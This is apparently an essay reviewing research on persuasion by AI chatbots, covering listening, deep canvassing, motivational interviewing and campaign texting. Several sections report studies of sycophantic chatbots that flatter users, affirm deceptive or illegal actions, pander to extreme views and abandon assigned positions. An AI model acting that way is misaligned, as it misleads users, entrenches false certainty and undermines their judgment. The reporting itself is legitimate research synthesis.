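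The estimate is more useful for showing how a low response rate limits a chatbot's effect. On its assumptions, a conversation is 100 times as persuasive as a YouTube advertisement, but few people start one. The paid advertisement for the chatbot reached 8,253 people, and only 73 of them sent at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or 0.04 votes per 100 people who see it, compared with 0.05 per 100 for the YouTube advertisement. Recruiting through Prolific would reach its limit much sooner, because the platform has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

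### Voters who reply to an AI's texts

Campaigns now start these conversations by text message, and some describe the purpose as listening. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, told CBS News that he used chatbots to make people feel "seen and listened to" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). A partner at Vector Political, a firm that provides such chatbots, said, "We're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before" (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). This listening includes collecting what voters tell the chatbots, which campaigns use to shape later messages.

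Vector Political, which has a product to sell, reports that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 5 to 20 of every 1,000 voters would have something like a real conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign with a reply rate of 1.7%, where 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three people in every 1,000. Reply rates also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

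People don't seem to avoid these conversations because the other party is a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would contact them, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. Participants were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human. In Britain, those who normally avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the chatbot.

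Participants still rated campaigns' use of AI more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale, thought worse of the organisation responsible, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. They also saw the contact as a much greater threat to their freedom when its purpose was openly persuasive. They were reacting to an imagined message, and agreeing to an imagined conversation takes no time. But a campaign could lose more goodwill among the many people who see its invitation than it gains from the few who accept.

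### Repeated conversations

Daily use of a chatbot might build trust in it and so give it more influence than a single conversation would show, but its influence can also fall with repeated exposure. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten quiz questions while a partner tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human. The rate for Claude then fell by about one point per question while the human rate stayed level, which reduced the lead to about four points by the tenth question.

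The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When participants remained confident of the right answer despite its arguments, they followed Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. They seem to have learned that this partner was unreliable, rather than grown tired of AI. This all happened in one sitting, on questions that mostly had checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot that someone consults for months. The result should concern a developer who relies on making many claims, some of them false, more than one whose chatbot mostly asks questions. On a political issue, though, people may never discover that a claim was false.

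### The search for effects in elections

Tadepalli argues that if AI is so persuasive, its influence should be visible by now. He points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and that Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost badly. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing produced by AI should have favoured the Republicans. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above two on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

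His explanation is that participants in experiments have volunteered their attention and may not hold their beliefs very strongly. That is plausible, but the election results are weak evidence for it, because AI-generated advertisements and fake accounts that post slogans don't hold conversations, and many other things affect elections and polling errors.

Even very persuasive chatbots could have had no detectable effect on the midterms. Suppose a party had texted every voter, 1.7% had replied, and each reply had led to a conversation as effective as the overt one about UBI. Support would have risen by 1.7% of 21 points, or less than 0.4 points, far too little to detect given a four-point polling error. The midterm results are therefore consistent with the claim that chatbots reach few people, but we can't infer from them how chatbots affect the people they do reach. An effect of that size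 could still decide a very close race, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge about their own result.

### What supporters of a listening chatbot can reply

Their best reply to the field experiment is that the stealth assistant didn't listen. If a man whose hours had been cut asked for help with a household budget, the stealth assistant would write the budget and add two sentences about UBI. A chatbot trained in deep canvassing would ask what losing the hours had been like for him and what would have helped, and he might then work out his own view of the policy. The experiment didn't test this second approach, since even its overt chatbot had the task of challenging people's positions.

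People also bring personal troubles to chatbots far more readily than political questions. Everyday money and work topics made up 4.5% of conversations on the experimental platform, over 100 times the share for abortion. This matters most for motivational interviewing, because a smoker who asks a chatbot why climbing stairs leaves her breathless has raised the subject herself. The objection that few conversations offer an opening therefore applies mainly to political persuasion, and much less to an AI counsellor whose clients come to it for help.

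Human canvassers don't reach most people either. They finish far more conversations per 100 people approached than the paid Meta advertisement produced, but a visit costs much more than showing someone an advertisement. If both win five supporters per 100 conversations, each supporter costs about $53 with the chatbot and roughly $300 with canvassers. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage, because 29 of the 102 people who started a paid conversation sent only one message, which is too few to exchange personal stories.

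No published trial with the safeguards of the Miami study appears to have tested a listening chatbot on people who were free to ignore it. Offer-Westort and colleagues came close by sending messages over social media, but the messages were prewritten, and unequal dropout left the effect uncertain. A better trial would invite voters to talk, randomly assign those who reply to a listening conversation or a placebo, and survey both groups months later. Texting firms already conduct thousands of such conversations, so they would only need to add the placebo and the surveys.

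## Whether being listened to changes minds

A chatbot has to listen well only if listening is part of what changes people's minds. Kalla and Broockman's first immigration experiment could not show whether it is, because it removed the stories and some of the listening at the same time. A later experiment separated the two, and its result suggests that the stories matter more than the listening.

### Stories with and without listening

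In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) arranged video calls of about ten minutes on unauthorised immigration between 1,485 people in the United States and trained professional canvassers. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser would tell each participant a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser would listen to the participant's opinions attentively and without judgment. Participants therefore got the story, the listening, both or neither. The researchers surveyed them straight after the call and again five weeks later.

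The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change lasted until the second survey. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and think harder about the subject, but it did not make the conversation more persuasive.

This result deserves extra weight because Broockman and Kalla had argued that listening was part of what made their method work. In these calls, listening had two of the effects that were supposed to make it persuasive, but it did not shift people's views on immigration any further. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, told the Hebrew University that listening has clear value between people, but "its role in changing minds may be more limited than previously thought."

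Extra thought may not help a persuader because it can lead people toward the persuader's view or away from it. A woman who thinks hard about an immigrant student's story may notice how much he has in common with her son, or she may remember what her son still owes in student loans and become less sympathetic.

The trial can't rule out a small contribution from listening. If the four groups were equal in size, about 370 people heard the story with good listening and about 370 without, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.14 SD on the difference between them. Adjusting for people's earlier answers narrows this margin, but deep canvassing as a whole usually has an effect of only about 0.10 SD, so listening could add a few hundredths undetected.

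The result also depends on how badly the other canvassers listened. In a study of listening training, *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, participants discussed their strengths of character. The training made little difference, perhaps because the pleasant topic led people in both groups to listen well anyway. Good listening in both groups can't fully explain the result on immigration, since participants in the video calls noticed the difference in listening and liked the better listeners more.

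### Softening a view and moving it

Other experiments, many of them run by the psychologist Guy Itzchakov, find that listening does change attitudes. *Listening to Understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments in which people faced a listener who disagreed with them. The first used a video scenario, and the other three used live conversations. The researchers varied whether the listening was poor, moderate or good. Good listeners paid attention, paraphrased and asked relevant questions, and none of the listeners tried to persuade anyone.

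Speakers' attitudes became less extreme after good listening. This was mostly true even of people who were certain of their view or considered it a moral matter. Itzchakov and colleagues propose that speakers who feel comfortable with and connected to the listener have less need to defend a position and can examine it more honestly. Speakers may then notice its weak points without hearing any counterarguments.

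This is compatible with the results of the video calls, because softening a view is different from moving it towards a particular position. Suppose half of a group strongly oppose a policy and half strongly support it, at −4 and +4 on a scale from −5 to +5, where extremity is the distance from zero.

| | Opponents | Supporters | Average view | Average extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −4 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
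| After everyone softens by one point | −3 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| After everyone moves one point towards support | −3 | +5 | +1 | 4 |

Itzchakov and colleagues measured how extreme people's attitudes were, while the immigration trial measured movement towards the canvasser's side. Average support alone would not show the softening of attitudes, nor would extremity alone show the persuasion.

That explanation works only if people start on both sides of an issue. When most of a group is hostile, softening their views is the same as persuading them, and Itzchakov and colleagues cite earlier work in which speakers became less prejudiced after good listening. If listening makes people more open-minded, it should also have made people in the immigration trial more receptive to the immigrant's story, but it didn't. So the two lines of research partly conflict on prejudice. The immigration trial is the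 better guide to canvassing because it tested listening together with a persuasive story and followed people for five weeks.

Listening may also soften political views less than other views. In *Listening to Understand*, the listener expressed disagreement only briefly and was not a member of an opposing group. Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, ran three experiments about conversations with a supporter of the other party. Good listening made people feel more open towards their opponents but did not change their political attitudes. The evidence is weak, though, because participants only recalled a past conversation or imagined one after reading a description or watching a video.

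### A receptive chatbot and a blunt one

The most direct test of a listening chatbot produced a result similar to that of the video calls. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) analysed data from 1,035 US adults across two experiments. Participants gave their views on four divisive issues: gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and American involvement in the war in Ukraine. Each then explained their most extreme view in at least three sentences, and a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini argued against it. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

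The chatbots differed in how they argued. The blunt chatbot avoided language that shows openness to another view. The listening chatbot hedged its claims, acknowledged what the participant had said and ended every message with a question or another sign of active listening. The first experiment also included a receptive chatbot that did not add the questions. A comparison group chatted about firefighters.

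| Outcome | Listening chatbot compared with firefighter chat | Listening chatbot compared with blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme view on the issue | 0.27 SD | No detectable difference |
| Warmth towards people who disagree | 0.23 SD | 0.55 SD |
| Kinder description of people who disagree | 0.31 SD | 0.31 SD |
| Willingness to talk to someone who disagrees | Not compared | 0.29 SD |
| Willingness to talk to the same AI again | Not compared | 1.35 SD |

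The blunt chatbot made views less extreme by 0.28 SD compared with the firefighter chat, almost exactly as much as the listening chatbot did. The arguments therefore seem to have caused the change. Participants rated the listening chatbot 3.5 SD higher than the blunt one on how well it listened, so too little difference in manner can't explain the similar results.

The chatbot's manner did affect how people felt about their opponents. Judging by the figures for warmth, the blunt chatbot left people about 0.3 SD colder toward them than the firefighter chat did, so part of the benefit of listening came from avoiding harm. Listening also raised intellectual humility (people's readiness to admit that their view might be wrong) by 0.26 SD. Participants wrote more receptively when the chatbot did, but this didn't carry over to their replies to another person's opinion on a different topic.

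These results support the information view about opinions and the canvassers' view about feelings. The difference matters for deep canvassing because its clearest successes concern feelings about a group. But Hruschka and Appel asked about people who hold an opposing opinion, and someone can warm to supporters of gun control without warming to immigrants.

The experiments have other weaknesses. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ detectably in how extreme their views became, so the finding on extremity depends on combining the two experiments. All the outcomes come from surveys taken right after the chat. Hruschka and Appel also didn't test a chatbot that listened without arguing, which Itzchakov's research suggests trying. Some people may also respond badly to any chatbot that disagrees with them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making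 Scenarios* (2025), a study of 336 people, some participants with extreme views appeared to become more entrenched, although that finding is exploratory.

### Feeling heard by a machine

Evidence suggests that people can feel heard by software, so an inability to do so is an unlikely explanation for the tie between the listening and blunt chatbots. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants felt more heard (by 0.82 SD) and better able to cope after reading replies from LLMs than after reading replies from human experts. The LLMs' lead over people without expertise was smaller, at 0.66 SD for feeling heard.

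People can feel understood by a chatbot without believing that it cares. People interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) doubted that a chatbot could share their emotions. They still felt understood when it remembered relevant details, recognised feelings they hadn't stated, or listened without immediately offering a solution, all much like what deep canvassers learn to do.

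Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested separately the effects of who wrote a message and who the recipient thought had written it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the messages were labelled accurately, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

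Medical advice shows the same pattern. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, participants rated a chatbot's replies as more empathic than physicians' replies (3.25 vs. 2.60). They also rated any reply higher if they thought a physician had written it. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

The label may matter less for persuasion, since the chatbot in the college fees trial did no better when it posed as a human. But the comparison is indirect, because someone who has just been harassed wants comfort, while someone discussing college fees may not care whether whoever they are talking to understands them.

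### Listening without agreeing

A chatbot can also make a person feel heard by agreeing with everything they say, which researchers call sycophancy. Itzchakov and colleagues' definition of listening requires goodwill towards the speaker, but not agreement. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a new cycle lane has ruined his street. A good listener might reply that the man misses being able to park outside his door. A sycophantic chatbot would reply that he is right and the council ignored the residents. Both replies may please him, but the second gives him another reason to hold his view.

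Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable chatbot made them less so. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot because it validated them, but their attitudes changed because of the one-sided facts it gave them. This is much like the result of the experiments on listening, where attitudes also changed because of the content of the conversation.

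Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This makes it harder to use chatbots to open people's minds, because people are likely to trust the sycophantic ones more.

A chatbot can encourage false certainty without any praise, by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, a sycophantic source draws evidence from *p*(*d* | *h**), the probability of each piece of evidence *d* if the user's hypothesis *h** were true, rather than from how the world actually works. A user who takes that evidence for an honest sample will become more confident in the hypothesis, however well they reason.

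Suppose a woman is using a chatbot to help her discover the rule behind a series of numbers. She thinks the rule might be "even numbers that go up by two", but considers the true rule, "any rising numbers", equally likely. The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, which fits both. If each such example is twice as likely under her rule as under the true one, three examples raise the odds on her rule from 1:1 to 8:1, or 89%, although she has learned nothing. When people searched for number rules with real chatbots, an ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm their guesses. People did better when they were shown random sequences that fitted the true rule, because some of those sequences contradicted what they expected.

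*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. PsyPost describes one of the paper's experiments, in which people spent eight rounds discussing a real dispute from their past with a chatbot that either flattered them or pushed back. Across the experiments, people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship. Because the comparison was with a chatbot that challenged people, this doesn't show that they would have been more willing to reconcile without any AI.

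Ordinary chatbots may do less damage to people's judgment than these results suggest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet among people who started with opposite leanings, those who chatted with the AI ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to push people apart.

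A more sycophantic version brought people's views closer together by less, but it still didn't push them further apart than no chat did. People evidently encountered something they hadn't considered even in a slanted conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. The result doesn't contradict Rathje and colleagues, who also found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from models instructed to flatter or disagree.

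People's choices did not converge more when the AI asked them more questions, and flattery did not seem to make them more willing to accept criticism. The researchers didn't randomise the number of questions, so a chatbot designed to ask good ones might do better.

### When the chatbot changes sides

A chatbot that adapts to what it is told may also drop the position it is meant to defend. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement by an LLM, and others debated a chatbot that had taken a position. The participants' opinions hardly changed, but the chatbot's position moved considerably towards the participant's. Both moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant.

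A change of position by the chatbot or the participant was most likely in exchanges where the participant told a personal story. Deep canvassers ask voters for such stories. A volunteer who hears about a voter's unpaid fines can sympathise and still support driving licences for immigrants. A chatbot that hears the same story may adopt the voter's view, and then it is no longer trying to persuade the voter, even if it still seems attentive.

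The same thing happens when the users are simulated. *AI Pandering* used LLMs to play users with various political views in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and they pandered most to users with extreme views. Explicit instructions can prevent this, but the chatbot in the college fees trial kept to its position by arguing when a canvasser would have listened. A developer has to get a model to hold its position without constantly defending it, which is harder than getting it to do either alone.

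### Whether listening keeps people talking

Canvassers could reply that listening matters before any persuasion begins, because a voter who expects a lecture closes the door and never hears the canvasser's story. The experiments so far can't test this properly, because Santoro and colleagues' participants had already agreed to a video call, and Hruschka and Appel's had to send six messages before they could continue with the survey.

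Listening could win many more supporters by keeping people in the conversation, even if it makes a completed conversation no more persuasive. Suppose 100 people start a conversation with each of two chatbots, and 30 finish with the blunt one and 60 with the one that listens. If each chatbot persuades 5% of the people who finish, the listening one would win three supporters, compared with one or two for the blunt one.

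The best evidence for this reply is the last row of the table on the two chatbots, which shows that people were far more willing to talk to the listening one again. That difference of 1.35 SD is several times larger than any effect on attitudes in the same experiments. But saying yes in a survey is easier than coming back. In *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, good listening raised people's willingness to talk to political opponents by only 0.20 SD on average, and not in every experiment. People may also like a chatbot's replies and still choose to talk to a human, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found.

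Flattery may also keep people talking. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, and a neutral one, which used a second AI to remove validation from its replies. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

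Feeling understood in this way did not make people more open-minded. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either talk to one of the three chatbots over three weeks or have no AI conversations. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those who talked to the neutral one, and the feeling grew over time, but their intellectual humility was no higher (a difference of 0.01 SD). Hruschka and Appel's chatbot, which listened and disagreed, did increase humility, but they measured it on only one political issue, right after the chat.

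A developer who judges a chatbot by how long people stay could therefore end up rewarding agreement instead of listening. But people seem to want only so much agreement. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their already sycophantic AI more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again.

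## Whether people persuade themselves when an AI asks the questions

In the experiments on listening, opinions depended more on the content of a conversation than on the listener's manner. But that content can come from the person being persuaded. According to the theory behind motivational interviewing, people are moved by what they hear themselves say. A smoker who explains why she wants to quit has made the case herself, so she has little reason to dispute it. A chatbot that worked this way would only need to ask good questions, without supplying facts or stories.

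The technical hypothesis, as Borsari and colleagues describe it, is that a skilled counsellor increases the client's change talk and reduces their sustain talk, which makes the client more likely to change. The relational hypothesis is that change results from the counsellor's empathy instead.

### From skill to talk to behaviour

Researchers test the chain by recording sessions and classifying what the counsellor and the client say. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 such studies with 3,025 participants, most of whom drank or used drugs. Skills that motivational interviewing (MI) teaches, such as reflections, are called MI-consistent, while MI-inconsistent behaviour includes confronting clients, warning them and giving advice they didn't ask for. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

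| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| More MI-consistent skills and more change talk | 0.55 |
| More MI-consistent skills and more sustain talk | 0.40 |
| More MI-inconsistent behaviour and more sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Higher share of MI-consistent skills and higher share of change talk | 0.11 |
| More change talk and more drinking or other risky behaviour later | −0.01 |
| More sustain talk and more risky behaviour later | 0.19 |
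| Higher share of change talk and more risky behaviour later | −0.16 |

The two largest correlations may partly reflect the length of the sessions, because longer sessions contain more reflections from the counsellor and more client statements both for and against change. Measuring change talk as a share of those client statements avoids this problem. If a client makes 12 statements in favour of cutting down and eight against, the share is 60%, however long the session lasts. On this measure, the correlation between the counsellor's skill and the client's talk is only 0.11.

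If skill worked only by shifting the balance of talk, its correlation with later behaviour would be about 0.11 × 0.16, or 0.02, which is close to zero. That probably understates the value of skill. Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, point out that counsellors in such studies have usually trained to a high standard, so their skill varies too little to produce a strong correlation. They describe one trial that deliberately used 18 counsellors ranging from beginners to experts. Young men who had a highly rated session did better than those who had none, but those who had a poorly rated session did not.

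The evidence is stronger for sustain talk, which is clients' arguments for staying the same. Clients who did more of it had worse outcomes, while the amount of change talk, taken alone, didn't predict later behaviour. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, an analysis of counselling in Goa, India, similarly attributes better drinking outcomes to less talk against change rather than more talk in favour of it. It also suggests that change talk may matter only when counsellors are experienced and clients' alcohol problems are severe.

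So the evidence fits a weaker version of the theory, in which counsellors help mainly by not provoking clients to defend the old habit. Even that version is uncertain, because nobody randomly assigned clients to speak for or against the habit. A man who says he can't imagine a Friday without beer may be accurately predicting that he will drink, rather than talking himself into it.

Magill and colleagues found no support for the relational hypothesis, since counsellors' empathy did not predict clients' later behaviour. However, most of the counsellors scored well on empathy, so the studies provide little evidence about what happens when it is missing. If the result holds, a chatbot could seem less caring than a human counsellor and still be as effective.

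### Chatbots as counsellors

Ali and colleagues tested their counsellor for smokers, called MIBot, on 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. The team recruited and paid them through Prolific. Each had one text conversation with the chatbot, typically lasting 19 minutes, and rated three things from 0 to 10:

| Average rating | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
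| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence in succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The team's main measure was confidence, because earlier research had found that it predicts quitting better than the other two ratings do. It rose by 1.7 points over the week. About 60% of participants became more confident, and 28% didn't change. The rise in readiness was small enough to be due to chance.

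The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise the chatbot caused. This is a serious problem because the team started with 159 smokers and kept mainly those who rated their confidence at five or below. Some of them probably gave a lower rating than usual that day. A smoker whose confidence is usually about five might answer three on Tuesday and five the following week without talking to anyone. Averages rise for this reason whenever researchers select people for low scores and then ask them again.

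Ali and colleagues cite a study of human counsellors in which confidence rose by 2.5 points after five sessions over ten weeks. Confidence rose by about two-thirds as much after one session with MIBot, but the participants were different, and there is the same uncertainty about how much their confidence would have risen anyway.

MIBot followed MI closely. An automated assessment classified 98% of its statements and questions as consistent with MI, compared with 92% in a collection of high-quality human demonstrations. Change talk made up 59% of what participants said for or against quitting, compared with 53% in the demonstrations. The assessment used GPT-4o, which also ran the chatbot. Two clinicians and two other team members checked the assessment by classifying ten of the transcripts themselves, and the agreement was substantial.

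These scores show that an LLM can produce the kind of conversation MI calls for. They are much weaker evidence that anyone will stop smoking, because the human studies found only weak links between a counsellor's technique, the client's talk and later behaviour.

Participants rated MIBot's empathy at 42 out of 50. Nurses in an earlier study averaged 46, and 48% of their patients' ratings were perfect, compared with 11% of MIBot's. MIBot did poorly on showing interest in the participant as a whole person and on helping to make a plan. The weakness in planning may matter more for quitting, and it could result from the instruction to delay planning until sustain talk subsides.

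*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies of MI by LLMs test a single model. MIBot ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so its results may understate what current models can do.

Newer studies have compared chatbots with people, but the clients were acting. In *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026), 18 adults talked about exercise with three coaches: an LLM called Aimi, a human with basic training in motivational interviewing (MI), and a scripted chatbot. Aimi's software tracks which stage of MI the conversation has reached and plans a strategy before writing each reply. In the typical session with Aimi, 91% of the participant's relevant statements favoured change, compared with 73% with the human and 67% with the scripted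 chatbot.

The LLM's better result doesn't show that participants persuaded themselves, because the researchers had told all 18 to play someone inactive, and 12 already met the guidelines for exercise. A woman who runs three times a week can pretend she would like to start walking to work without changing her mind about exercise. The participants' own ratings, including how motivated they felt, did not differ detectably between the coaches. Some found that Aimi was too long-winded and reflected their words back to them too often.

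For *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026), Hu, Yang and colleagues trained three small Chinese-language models on 2,000 conversations that GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of motivational interviewing. Two researchers played the models' clients. The models came close to real counsellors on overall ratings but offered fewer complex reflections, in which a counsellor guesses at what lies behind a client's words. Hu and colleagues recommend using such models to support counsellors rather than replace them.

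Testing the whole chain would require randomly assigning real clients to a chatbot and then measuring what they do. Ali and colleagues plan a trial comparing one session of MIBot with a simpler digital programme. *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the published plan for a randomised trial of a chatbot that uses MI with adolescents who have problems with gaming or social media.

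### Questions about political opinions

Political experiments have randomised what the chatbot does, providing a harder test of self-persuasion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, included motivational interviewing (MI) because they expected it to work best. In MI, the chatbot asks people for their own reasons to reconsider, which gives them nothing to argue with.

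The team ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move each person away from their starting position in one of four ways: a general written message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn motivational interview.

Motivational interviewing (MI) was often the least effective of the four approaches. It had no detectable effect on attitudes toward immigration, while the other three shifted them by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. It did shift attitudes in the experiment on teachers. The samples were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 points between approaches, so a large advantage for MI would probably have shown up.

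The transcripts suggest one reason. When the AI argued, its text differed clearly between the liberal and conservative sides. In the motivational interviews, its text was much the same whichever side it was promoting, because it offered no arguments and responded to whatever the person raised. If the AI asks a man who wants less immigration an open question about it, he will probably explain why he wants less, which is sustain talk. The AI had only six turns to move the conversation past that, whereas the human sessions in Magill and colleagues' analysis averaged 42 minutes.

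Argyle and colleagues also tested whether people change their minds more when they think actively about an argument, which psychologists call elaboration. Conversation should encourage this, since the person has to reply. But the arguing chatbot did no better than a single general message. By contrast, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Those conversations could run to ten turns and often contained many factual claims. Conversation may therefore help because it leaves room for more information, not because replying makes people think harder, but neither experiment separated these two explanations.

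A chatbot that only asks questions has had more success at moderating extreme opinions. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, a website built for research on public debate. In the first, about gun regulation and mental illness, an AI asked people to state the arguments for their position. People with extreme views moderated them more after this than those who instead wrote a reflective paragraph alone, talked to an AI about their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar.

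*Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), the registration of what appears to be the same project, describes the method. The AI uses Socratic questioning, asking open questions about a person's reasoning without giving answers or opinions. The registration lists an average time of about two minutes.

The second experiment compared this AI with the grammar checker on abortion, handguns and voter ID. Again, people with extreme views became more moderate. They also gave more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the effect went beyond their answers on a rating scale.

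This supports asking questions, but the theory of self-persuasion doesn't predict it. The AI asked people to argue for what they already believed, which should have made them more certain. Instead, they considered other perspectives more, and the quality of their arguments did not explain the change. Perhaps a follow-up question leads people to notice a case that their argument doesn't cover. If someone says that nobody with a mental illness should own a gun, asking what counts as a mental illness might remind them of a brother who once took antidepressants.

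The result is also of limited use to a canvasser, because softening views on both sides may not increase overall support. Argyle and colleagues gave their chatbot the harder task of moving people in a chosen direction.

### Arguing for the other side

A more direct way to test self-persuasion is to make people argue for something they don't believe. In earlier classroom research, students who did this often became less polarised. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) expected conversations with GPT-5.1 to have the same effect.

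Researchers randomly assigned 527 US adults to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as voting by post. Most argued with an AI, which always took the side opposite the one they were assigned, and 58 wrote an essay instead. For example, if a supporter of postal voting was assigned to argue against it, the AI defended it.

People who argued for their own view moved 0.20 SD further towards the other side than people who argued against it, and they also warmed more to those who disagreed with them. Arguing for their own view with the AI moved people 0.43 SD further towards the opposing view than writing an essay for their own view did. Among people who argued against their own view, using the AI brought no such gain over writing an essay, and it left them understanding the other side less well, by 0.53 SD.

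People changed their views more when they heard the other side's case from the AI than when they had to make it themselves. This supports the information view but doesn't rule out self-persuasion. A woman who favored postal voting but had to argue against it, for example, heard an articulate AI give her new reasons to keep her opinion, which may have cancelled the effect of her own arguments. According to an automated check, 17% of those assigned to argue against their own view didn't do so, which would also have weakened any effect.

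A less combative AI reduced the problem. Some participants debated an AI that tried to win, and others had a discussion with an AI that looked for common ground. Among people arguing against their own view, the discussion narrowed the gap between their ratings of their own side and the other side by 0.26 SD more than the debate did. Among people arguing for their own view, the AI's style had no detectable effect.

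There may also have been a delayed benefit. Over the two weeks after the first session, people who had argued against their own view became slightly more inclined to take other people's perspectives in general (0.17 SD). Zhu and colleagues suggest that participants forgot the AI's arguments sooner than the ones they had worked to produce themselves. The evidence is weak because the team hadn't planned the analysis in advance, a third of participants didn't return, and the comparison with essay writing included only ten essay writers.

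### Arguing back less

People can also persuade themselves not to change. Someone who argues with a canvasser hears himself defend his existing opinion, and the evidence on sustain talk (what people say against changing) suggests that this may matter more than anything he says in favour of changing.

An AI questioner may have an advantage over a human one. The researchers Lu and Tormala found that people were more open to a political message when they thought an AI had written it (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). Lu suggests that labelling information as coming from an AI could lead people to consider opposing views less defensively.

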